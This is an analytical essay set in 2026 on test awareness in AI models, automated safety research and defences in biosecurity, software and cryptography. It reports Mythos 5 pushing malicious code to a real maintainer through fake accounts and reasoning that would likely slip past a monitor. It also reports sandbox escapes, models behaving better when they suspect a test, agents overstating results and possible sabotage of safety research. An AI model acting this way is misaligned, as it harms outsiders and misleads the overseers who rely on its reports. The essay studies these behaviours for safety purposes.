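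A model can pass a safety test because it refuses to do harm or because it can't. If it passes only because it can't, we learn little about the next model. AISI came across this difference after an accident of its own in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on. The model submitted malicious code to a project run by a real person who had no part in the test, then created fake accounts to pressure that person into approving it.

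In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked whether other models would do the same. They built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a permitted target, and gave every model a summary of earlier failed attempts at the start. They then counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
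|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

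GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of an obstacle, such as a step it couldn't complete. The next two models in the table, also from OpenAI, were not safe in this respect, so GPT-5.5's score was a poor guide to them. The figure for GPT-6 Astra may be too high, because in 89 percent of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed it was on the real internet.

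The Anthropic models do not follow a steady trend. UK AISI had also found uneven results in earlier sabotage tests. Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to continue it at all. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model's successor will be only slightly better or worse.

Lessons can also fail to transfer within a single model, from answering questions to carrying out a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed Mythos 5's original task in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the software's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With more of this information, the model was more likely to say, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. Even when the researchers explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A developer who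 had only asked Mythos 5 about such cases would have learned very little about how it would act in them.

Mythos 5's reasoning was also a poor guide for a monitor. The model often argued that its target was simulated, citing evidence that didn't support this. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the monitor that Anthropic uses to review past activity would probably have missed a similar incident at the company, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem justified.

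### How misbehaviour can fall while measurement gets worse

Later Claude models look much better at staying inside a sandbox. Help Net Security reported that when Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39 percent of scenarios. The rate was 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Kovacs (2026) also described the decline in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

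Over the same period, the models became more likely to suspect they were being tested. In the AISI simulations, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 2 percent of runs. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 percent of cases in a different test by the institute.

These two changes could be connected. Let s be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, and suppose it misbehaves at rate r₁ when it suspects one and r₂ when it doesn't. The tester measures

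m = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂.

Suppose r₁ stays at 1.5 percent and r₂ at 40 percent. If s is 2 percent, the tester measures a misbehaviour rate of 39 percent. If s rises to 96 percent, the measured rate falls to 3 percent. This matches the fall between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, although the model behaves just as badly as before when it doesn't suspect a test. This is not an estimate of what happened, because the two misbehaviour rates are invented and the values of s come from tests quite unlike Anthropic's sandbox. Real improvement could produce the same fall, and we can't tell from the sandbox figures alone which explanation is right.

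In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice tried to separate the two by telling models about the test. peralice planted an easy way to cheat in a task and began some prompts with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it, but it cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34 percent to 7 percent. That result matters for Mythos 5.2 because it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

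Four days earlier, peralice had reported that models often keep cheating when a test is obvious. Across a wider set of baited tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and it sometimes misreported the numbers its own code used. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the results hold up, Fable 5.2 is less honest elsewhere than its low cheating rate on baited tests suggests.

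Anthropic also looked for test awareness inside its models. Internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Examining a model's internals may still be necessary, because *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a Mythos model that acted on its awareness of a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

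Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack when it believes there is no real victim. AISI still advises evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence, since Mythos 5 thought its target was simulated when the target was a real person.

*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation. AISI's own report says only that it cannot confidently attribute the better behavior to better alignment.

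The sandbox figures do not amount to a thirteenfold fall in hazard. Even if the improvement is entirely real, running 13 times as many agents would cause about as many incidents as before, and a more capable model could do more damage in each one. Anthropic does not treat the figures as a thirteenfold fall. It raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low, citing uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests, and the rating was still low for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

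Anthropic's safety case relies on lessons from earlier models carrying over to newer ones. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, cites the company's experience with earlier models as one argument against hidden, severe misalignment. The same report lists sudden changes with scale and undetected test awareness among its limitations, and either could make that experience misleading.

Test awareness also complicates Amodei's view that newer models are better research subjects. Newer models show more of the behaviour that worries people, but they are harder to learn from if they act differently when studied. If test awareness keeps rising, researchers could learn less from each new generation unless their methods improve as quickly. Work on existing models could produce some of those methods. Developers could also repeat peralice's comparison for every release and publish both rates.

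### Doing future safety research on small models

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt mostly accepts the argument that work on current models is less valuable because future ones will be so different. But he expects models about as capable as today's to remain useful even when much stronger ones exist. One reason is that developers may not be able to build a far more capable model and still be confident that it isn't scheming against them. The best model they trust might then be about as capable as today's, and they would need it to supervise the models they don't trust. They would also need it for experiments, because researchers have to compare a misaligned model with one they know is aligned to test a method for detecting misalignment.

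His other reason is that small models need less computing power, which may be scarcer than labor once AI systems do most of the work of running experiments. Suppose an experiment requires a million runs of a large model, and an AI researcher uses a thousand runs of the same model to design it. Greenblatt argues that it would be worth using ten times as much computing power on design to find an equally informative experiment on a model that needs a hundredth as much per run. The total would fall from 1,001,000 runs of the large model to the equivalent of 20,000. Researchers could therefore do a large part of safety work on small models and extrapolate the results to larger ones, as developers already do when they plan improvements in capability.

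If he is right, methods and test environments built now will still be in use later, which makes learning-by-waiting more valuable. He also concludes that researchers should favor methods with a clear reason to work at any scale over methods that happen to work on today's models.

The savings depend on the small experiment's results holding for the large model. That is plausible for emergent misalignment, which appears even in tiny models, but less certain for supply-chain attacks. In the 100 challenges, GPT-5.5 never attempted to deliver an attack, but it sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders. Researchers who counted only attempted deliveries would have missed this possible warning about stronger models. Small models are least useful for studying failures that require skill, so researchers would still need to check those results on a strong model.

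## Can stronger models do the safety research themselves?

Greenblatt expects AI systems to eventually do most of the work of running experiments. If he is right, developers may gain more from a stronger model's labour than from studying its behaviour. Few people work full time on AI safety, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Once models can do research well, a month of delay could therefore produce more safety work than a year of delay beforehand. Bostrom also expects a burst of safety progress late in development. People who accept this argument want developers to keep building until models are good researchers, and then slow down. The drawback is that every step toward such models is hazardous.

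### Adding to human work or multiplying it

Suppose human researchers complete one unit of safety work a month, and AI researchers will later complete 20 a month. A one-month pause later would then yield more safety work than a year-long pause now, 20 units compared with 12.

How much early human research is worth depends on how human and AI labour combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post, describes two possibilities. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a fixed amount of work, and it doesn't matter whether humans or AIs do it. In the multiplicative model, people manage AI researchers, and the better they understand the problem, the more useful work they get out of the AI.

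The table assumes AI researchers get a six-month pause to work in, and it leaves out human work during those months. In the multiplicative rows, AI output is proportional to the human work done beforehand, and two years of that work are enough for an output of 20 units a month.

| Model | Early human research | Human work | AI work in the late pause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 years | 24 | 120 | 144 |
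| Additive | 3 years | 36 | 120 | 156 |
| Multiplicative | 2 years | 24 | 120 | 144 |
| Multiplicative | 3 years | 36 | 180 | 216 |

The third year of human research adds 12 units in the additive model and 72 in the multiplicative one. A late pause yields 20 units a month, so it would have to last 18 days longer to match the first gain and more than three and a half months longer to match the second.

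In the multiplicative model, a month of early research can still be worth less than a month of late pause. Starting from the third row, another month of early research adds 6 units, while another month of late pause adds 20. The early month is worth more only if the late pause will last about 23 months or longer. But early research and a late pause make each other more valuable, so a society that expects to pause later has more reason to fund human research now.

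The post concludes that researchers should start on ambitious ideas today. One reply objects that a shortage of expert supervisors won't hold AI research back for long. Its writer would rather improve methods of overseeing AI, because these would let developers use stronger models on any problem at the same risk. The post's author answers that nobody can measure that risk well enough to hold it constant. Both think the time before AI can do the research itself is worth using, but they disagree about how to use it.

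### What AI researchers can do so far

AI agents already do well on safety problems that a computer can score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. People will face a similar problem when they supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. After a week of tuning earlier methods, two of the researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and what the strong model could achieve if trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000.

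The agents' methods did not always carry over to new settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method closed 94 percent of the gap on mathematics problems and 47 percent on coding, but a trial on the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4 produced no statistically significant improvement. The company thinks this may be because its trial was simple, but it also warns that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

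*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten failures, including deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods, tried them on small open models and built on those that raised scores on several safety tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

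For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, since the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. But cheap trial and error is the benefit claimed in the labour argument. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

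Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet 5 was working to improve the audit score, so the result is weak evidence about failures the audit doesn't cover.

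Existing models supplied all of this labour, and researchers could keep using it during a pause. It therefore belongs in w, on the waiting side of the test for front-loading. Building sooner gains only the extra research that a stronger model could do.

Agents have done much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment research. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The graders rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

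The agents did the engineering with almost no help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but they lacked judgment about what to do next. They dropped promising ideas after small, badly designed tests, and one agent that had planned 42 hours of exploration settled on an approach after five. When an AI reviewer criticized their drafts, they added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

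A clear score doesn't guarantee success either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. Each could use 3,000 hours on specialized chips. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's didn't improve performance. Newer models that already knew the human method also fell short of it.

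Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. If people have to check every result this carefully, the number of people who can do so will limit how much useful research thousands of AI models can do.

Developers have since released stronger models than the ones in these studies, and the share of research that AI leads is rising quickly. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate covers research and development as a whole, which people still supervise, and it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

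AI can lead a quarter of the work without doubling its speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but in the company's view not yet twice as fast. If safety research speeds up by the same amount, a month of delay now yields less than two months' worth of work at the old pace. Research would have to go twelve times as fast for a month to yield a year's worth.

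### Where human insight still matters

The evidence on whether human insight multiplies AI labour is mixed. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, which fits the additive model. But in the earlier experiment, Wen and colleagues' agents got much further when each began from a different suggestion, even if the suggestion was vague. Without these suggestions, they all settled on similar ideas. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people still play a pivotal part when agents design new benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas.

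Any human advantage in judgment may not last. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026.

In both sets of safety experiments, though, people decided what to measure, and Chen and colleagues found that the choice mattered. When agents worked on a single benchmark, their improvements did not generalize. Early human work on good tests therefore probably makes later AI labour more productive, whereas early work on training methods may only add to what that labour produces. Researchers can build many of these tests with existing models, but they can't easily build one for a failure that will first appear in a stronger model. Without a test, the agents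 have no score to improve.

### The same labour speeds up capability research

Models that can do safety research can also help build their successors, and they may be better at building successors than at safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that capability researchers can train a model, score it, adjust the training and try again. Safety researchers can't put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results mean. Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only when an agent works for days.

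So far there is little direct evidence of such a gap. Epoch AI's agents failed at capability research and Chen's agents succeeded at safety research, both on tasks with a clear score. But this doesn't show that safety research is easier to automate, because Epoch AI's agents had to match a published innovation, while Chen's only had to beat ideas that people had developed in a day.

A gap would matter more if developers refused to slow down. Suppose, as in the earlier example, it takes two years to learn the safety lessons from a new model, and developers release a stronger generation every year.

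| Effect of AI labour | Safety work per generation | Time to next generation | Share done without a pause | Pause needed to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 12 months | 50% | 12 months |
| Both go 10 times as fast | 2.4 months | 1.2 months | 50% | 1.2 months |
| Capability 10 times, safety 4 times as fast | 6 months | 1.2 months | 20% | 4.8 months |

In the last row, AI labour cuts the necessary pause by more than half. It also makes skipping the pause worse, because the next generation arrives when researchers have finished only a fifth of the work. The labour argument therefore depends on how likely developers are to slow down once the AI researchers exist.

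### Safety results that nobody can check

More research is useful only if people can tell whether it is right. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that automated research could convince developers that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. Human researchers make mistakes too, but AI mistakes may be harder to catch. Training rewards models for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them.

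Another danger is that many AI-written studies may share the same flaw, because copies of one model wrote them all. Suppose five studies each have a 20 percent chance of missing a serious problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03 percent. If one shared assumption determines whether they all miss it, the chance is 20 percent. A developer who reads five reassuring studies may believe the chance is 0.03 percent when it is 20 percent. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but here developers might discover it only after releasing a misaligned model.

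A misaligned AI doing safety research might also sabotage it on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues set this possibility aside to show that the plan could fail without it, but they note that a scheming first generation of models could undermine the research meant to make the next one safe. The Decoder quotes a similar warning from Anthropic that occasional faults in self-improving systems could compound, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lost control.

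Most of the cheating researchers have caught so far was clumsy. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and reported no methods from those attempts. Usually an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score. They add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. Sabotage would probably harm safety research more than capability research, since a sabotaged capability project produces a visibly weaker model. Developers might therefore have to restrict safety work to models they trust while using stronger ones to advance capability.

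### Pausing before or after the AI researchers arrive

People who want a pause as soon as possible doubt that a late one would ever happen. By then, AI that can replace skilled workers would be worth so much that companies and investors would fight any limit on it. A small team with a good model might do work that once took a large laboratory, which would make secret projects harder to find. Company leaders deciding whether to stop would have to weigh a certain loss of profit against an uncertain catastrophe, and would be tempted to talk themselves into continuing. However, job losses from AI could turn the public against it and make a pause easier to win.

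These doubts change the first example, in which a month's pause yields one unit of safety work now and 20 later. If there is a 20 percent chance that the late pause happens, and only 20 percent of the AI's work is sound, the late month is worth 0.8 units on average and the early month is better. If both figures are 50 percent, the late month is worth 5 units. These estimates still overstate the late pause's value, because they assign unsound research a value of zero, and research that wrongly persuades people a model is safe does harm.

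Carlsmith thinks time matters even if AI systems do all the alignment work, and he regards automated alignment research as a key use of the time gained through restraint. He thinks human researchers are too few and too slow, and that governments would struggle to hold AI back for decades while those researchers caught up. He also doesn't think a company can solve the problem by slowing down alone late in development, since it can pause only for as long as its lead over competitors lasts.

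He favours restraints that continue at each new level of capability over relying entirely on one pause, early or late. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before moving to the next level. Researchers could then use whatever AI labour was available and trustworthy at each stage. AI might also help people find new ways to enforce restraint, though he expects it to be less useful there than in technical research, because restraint depends on political decisions.

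The amount of safety work developers need to do will also change as models improve. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt calls the investment needed to stay safe the "safety tax", and tentatively expects it to rise and then fall. It would be low for the first systems about as capable as people, because they would struggle to gain enough power to threaten humanity. It would peak with systems mildly or moderately smarter than people, then fall again for mature superintelligence, because by then researchers would have learned to build minds that need little supervision. He thinks automated capability research is also most likely to outpace automated safety research around the peak, although he accepts that the reverse could happen.

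If he is right, developers who keep building to get better AI researchers will increase both the amount of safety work they need and their ability to do it. One of his reasons for expecting a low tax at first already looks doubtful. He assumed that companies would watch for AI systems quietly working against them, but OpenAI had no monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Cotton-Barratt doesn't recommend leaving safety work to later models. He argues that safety work on the first dangerous systems cannot wait, and that people should start preparing the political agreements they will need when the tax is highest.

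## Which defences and institutions grow with time, whatever happens at the frontier?

Cotton-Barratt's advice to prepare political agreements early also applies to many protections built outside AI companies. Governments can stock respirators, hospitals can replace old software, and regulators can hire staff, all without a stronger model. Whatever these measures would achieve under the even plan counts towards w, the share of later hazard that society would remove without taking extra risk early.

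The size of w depends on what holds each protection back. If the limit is calendar time, as with a clinical trial, a slower frontier helps directly. If it is money or political will, a slower frontier helps only if somebody pays or a legislature acts. And if people need a frontier model to find the problem, waiting may not help at all. This is a rough sorting:

| Protection | Main limit | What would speed it up |
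|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Political will | A law that binds every supplier |
| Detecting new pathogens | Money | Sequencing samples that health agencies already collect |
| Stocks of respirators | Money | Steady funding |
| Vaccines | Calendar time | Factories that stay ready between outbreaks |
| Finding software flaws | Access to strong models | Early access for defenders |
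| Repairing software flaws | Skilled people | Paid maintainers, better-checked reports |
| Replacing old cryptography | Money and calendar time | Knowing where the old cryptography is |
| Verifying agreements on AI | Money and skilled people | Hardware to test on |
| AI regulation | Political will | Laws and plans written before a crisis |

### How much warning do defenders get?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

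Training the most capable model gets more expensive every year, but matching any given level of capability gets cheaper once someone has reached it. This creates a buffer between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. Toner notes that a task needing a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments that tried to stop such a capability from ever spreading would need more and more intrusive controls, so she would rather use the buffer to prepare. Developers can lengthen it by waiting before they release open versions of new models, and researchers can add time to prepare by forecasting a capability before it arrives.

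The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that Chinese and open models are about eight months behind the frontier and that AI's ability to attack computers doubles about every five months. At those rates, by the time these models match a given frontier model, the frontier is about three times as capable of such attacks, and defenders are still dealing with one threat when the next appears.

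Whether a faster frontier gives defenders more time depends on how soon everyone else catches up. Suppose a defence takes 24 months to build. At the usual pace, the capability it protects against first appears in month 12 and becomes widely available in month 20.

| Pace of development | First appears | Widely available | Months unprotected if work starts at first appearance | Months unprotected if work starts today |
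|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Month 12 | Month 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Frontier faster, others unaffected | Month 6 | Month 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Frontier faster, others follow 8 months behind | Month 6 | Month 14 | 16 | 10 |
| Slower everywhere | Month 24 | Month 32 | 16 | 0 |

Slowing down helps people who start today, but not those who wait until they see the capability, because they still have eight months to do 24 months of work. Building faster helps only in the second row, where the leading developers see the capability early and it would have spread in month 20 anyway. That row is the best case for "build to learn" as a way of preparing defences.

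The third row is probably closer to the truth, at least in part. The Institute for Progress wants US agencies to counter distillation, in which rivals train their models on the output of a leading one. Rivals who do this reach a given level of capability sooner when the leader moves faster. But if only the leading companies slowed down, the buffer would shrink.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, makes a broader case for preparing. Most proposals for managing AI risk would change which capabilities exist or who gets them, and Bernardi and colleagues argue that this becomes harder as more developers can build advanced systems. They want society to also reduce the harm a given level of capability can do, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For example, if criminals use AI to attack hospitals, the police can deter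 some attacks, patched software can stop others, and backups can limit the harm to patients from those that succeed. The paper calls the capacity to adapt in this way "resilience".

### Biology

Biological defences are slow to build, mostly for physical reasons. The Institute for Progress argues that attackers lack information and hands-on laboratory skill, which AI can increasingly supply, while defenders lack factories and equipment. Attacks also cost less than defences and take less time to deploy. If so, a stronger frontier model helps attackers more than defenders, and extra time before one arrives is especially valuable.

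How much AI already helps attackers is unclear. Studies had measured no significant benefit to novices by mid-2025. The UK AI Security Institute's later experiment on writing virus protocols suggests that AI does help them, but writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out.

Vaccines show how long a defence can take even when money is plentiful. Scientists published the genome of the virus behind COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first vaccines to pass large trials about eleven months later. A longer adaptation buffer would not have given developers a head start on that vaccine, since nobody can make a vaccine for a pathogen they have never seen. But governments can shorten the wait after an outbreak. The Institute for Progress wants them to pay for "warm-base" manufacturing, factories that stay ready between emergencies, and to promise in advance to buy antiviral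 drugs that work against many viruses.

Other measures could work from the first day of an outbreak. Respirators filter any airborne pathogen, and a government can buy them at any time. The institute also wants large trials of ultraviolet light and glycol vapors for cleaning indoor air. Running those trials and installing the equipment in buildings will take time.

Detection depends mainly on money. The institute recommends that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention spend $80 million a year on metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. The agency would add it to networks that already test travelers, wastewater and patients. Early warning is very useful because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, an outbreak found 20 days sooner is a sixteenth of the size.

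DNA screening could start soonest, because it depends mainly on a rule. Companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying and whether the sequence belongs to something dangerous. An attacker turned away by one company can try another, so the institute wants Congress to require every supplier to screen, and waiting helps only if Congress does so.

AI companies control one defence themselves, the safeguards on their own models. oliviahelens, who works on biosecurity at the Institute for Progress and helped write its recommendations, says Anthropic at first blocked its Fable model from answering any question about biology. The company has since cut such refusals by about 85 percent with the help of better classifiers, programs that judge whether a request is dangerous. It could make that improvement while the model was in use, without building a stronger one.

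oliviahelens also argues that most of these steps are cheap by the standards of national security, have support from both parties and would make people safer however AI develops. This makes it harder to explain why so many of them are still recommendations. Governments have known since at least 2020 what a pandemic can do. Anyone estimating w for biology should count what legislators are likely to fund, which may be much less than what they could build in the time.

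### Finding software flaws faster than people can fix them

In computer security, frontier models have helped defenders significantly. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving software companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws. Mozilla shipped 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos found in Firefox. The developer who writes as pancake and maintains the code-analysis program radare2 had used OpenAI's equivalent early in the year and fixed everything it found. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), he describes receiving 372 more reports from Anthropic's scanner, and he could spot no false positives among them.

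But radare2 is a hobby project of more than a million lines of code with one main maintainer, and its policy is to fix and publish any known flaw within 24 hours. At one fix per working day, the 372 reports would take him about a year and a half. Mozilla needed more than 100 developers and about two months to handle its 271.

The same thing is happening across open-source software. Anthropic's public dashboard, quoted by Openwall (2026), showed that by May 22 the company had reported 1,596 flaws to projects and knew of 97 fixes. By early November, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*, it had reported 5,087, and maintainers had fixed 629 of them. Over those five and a half months, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers fixed about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to work through the remaining reports, even if no new ones arrived. The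 true backlog is somewhat smaller, because some reports are duplicates and maintainers have good reasons not to act on others.

VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, gives a much bleaker count of 217 fixes for 37,966 findings in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen checked this against the dashboard and found the numbers correct but the comparison misleading. The 217 leaves out fixes that maintainers released without telling Anthropic, and most of the 37,966 findings had not reached a maintainer. The share of flaws reported by Anthropic that had been fixed rose from 6 percent in May to 12 percent in November.

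Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed flaws that it lacks the capacity to report. Outside firms had checked about 17 percent of its findings and judged 94 percent of those to be real. When the company started sending unchecked reports to projects that asked for them, it moved some of the checking onto their maintainers. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that many programs include, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as low in severity.

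Large companies can keep up with patching better than open-source maintainers can. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. The limit on patching is therefore mostly labour and money, and open-source maintainers have little of either, even though banks and hospitals run their code.

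A stronger model would find more flaws, but while thousands of reports are waiting, its discoveries would mostly lengthen the queue. It would help more if it could find the few flaws that attackers are most likely to use, or repair them itself. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger is exaggerated. The low number could also mean that maintainers repaired the rest in time, or that few attackers have a model like Mythos yet.

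The Institute for Progress proposes a three-year national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source code, with free computing power for the people who defend critical infrastructure. It also wants AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that rules out several common kinds of flaw, and hopes to secure the most important libraries before 2030. Both projects can use existing models, but they may still be too slow. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in August that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

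### The cryptographic flaws of December 2026

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never shared a secret communicate privately and check each other's signatures. The older schemes, RSA and elliptic curves, depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so cryptographers have designed post-quantum schemes around different problems. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that the US standards agency, NIST, published the first standards for these schemes in 2024, and that governments set deadlines running to 2035 for the switch. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that a 2026 executive order brought the US federal deadline forward to 2030 and that Google set its own deadline of 2029.

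That migration was already under way when work with AI models provided another reason for it. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies said that the public faced no immediate threat. Neither company has named the vulnerable schemes or published its methods. The internet company Cloudflare had received a briefing, and its chief executive advised people to assume the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves (post quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

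Frontier models revealed the problem here, but cryptographers had already spent years building the solution for a different reason, without needing those models. If cryptographers had waited for proof of a threat before designing new schemes, organizations would have had nothing to move to in December 2026.

The warning led Anthropic and OpenAI to speed up the migration of their own systems. They had expected it to take several more years, and they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Calendar time evidently wasn't what held them back, since two rich software companies could cut years from their schedules once they were alarmed.

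Most organizations will find it harder to migrate to post-quantum cryptography (PQC). The US National Security Agency's advice includes listing every place where a system uses public-key cryptography and deciding what to do about equipment that nobody can update. *State of Crypto Agility 2026* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a survey in which 38 percent of organizations said they had fully assessed their exposure to quantum attacks, and only 4 percent had fully automated the management of their digital certificates, the files that prove a website's identity. *Nearly half of enterprises have no one leading PQC migration* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its title from the result of another survey. Both surveys come from companies that sell security products, but they are consistent with a migration that lacks staff and attention more than technology.

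Even a fast migration to new cryptography can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The National Security Agency says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so each month of delay before December let them copy more messages, and no warning could reverse that.

It is harder to judge how much frontier development helps defenders. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, defenders gain by finding flaws first. But the weaknesses had gone unnoticed for decades, and if adversaries find them with models that follow the frontier, faster development also means they find them sooner.

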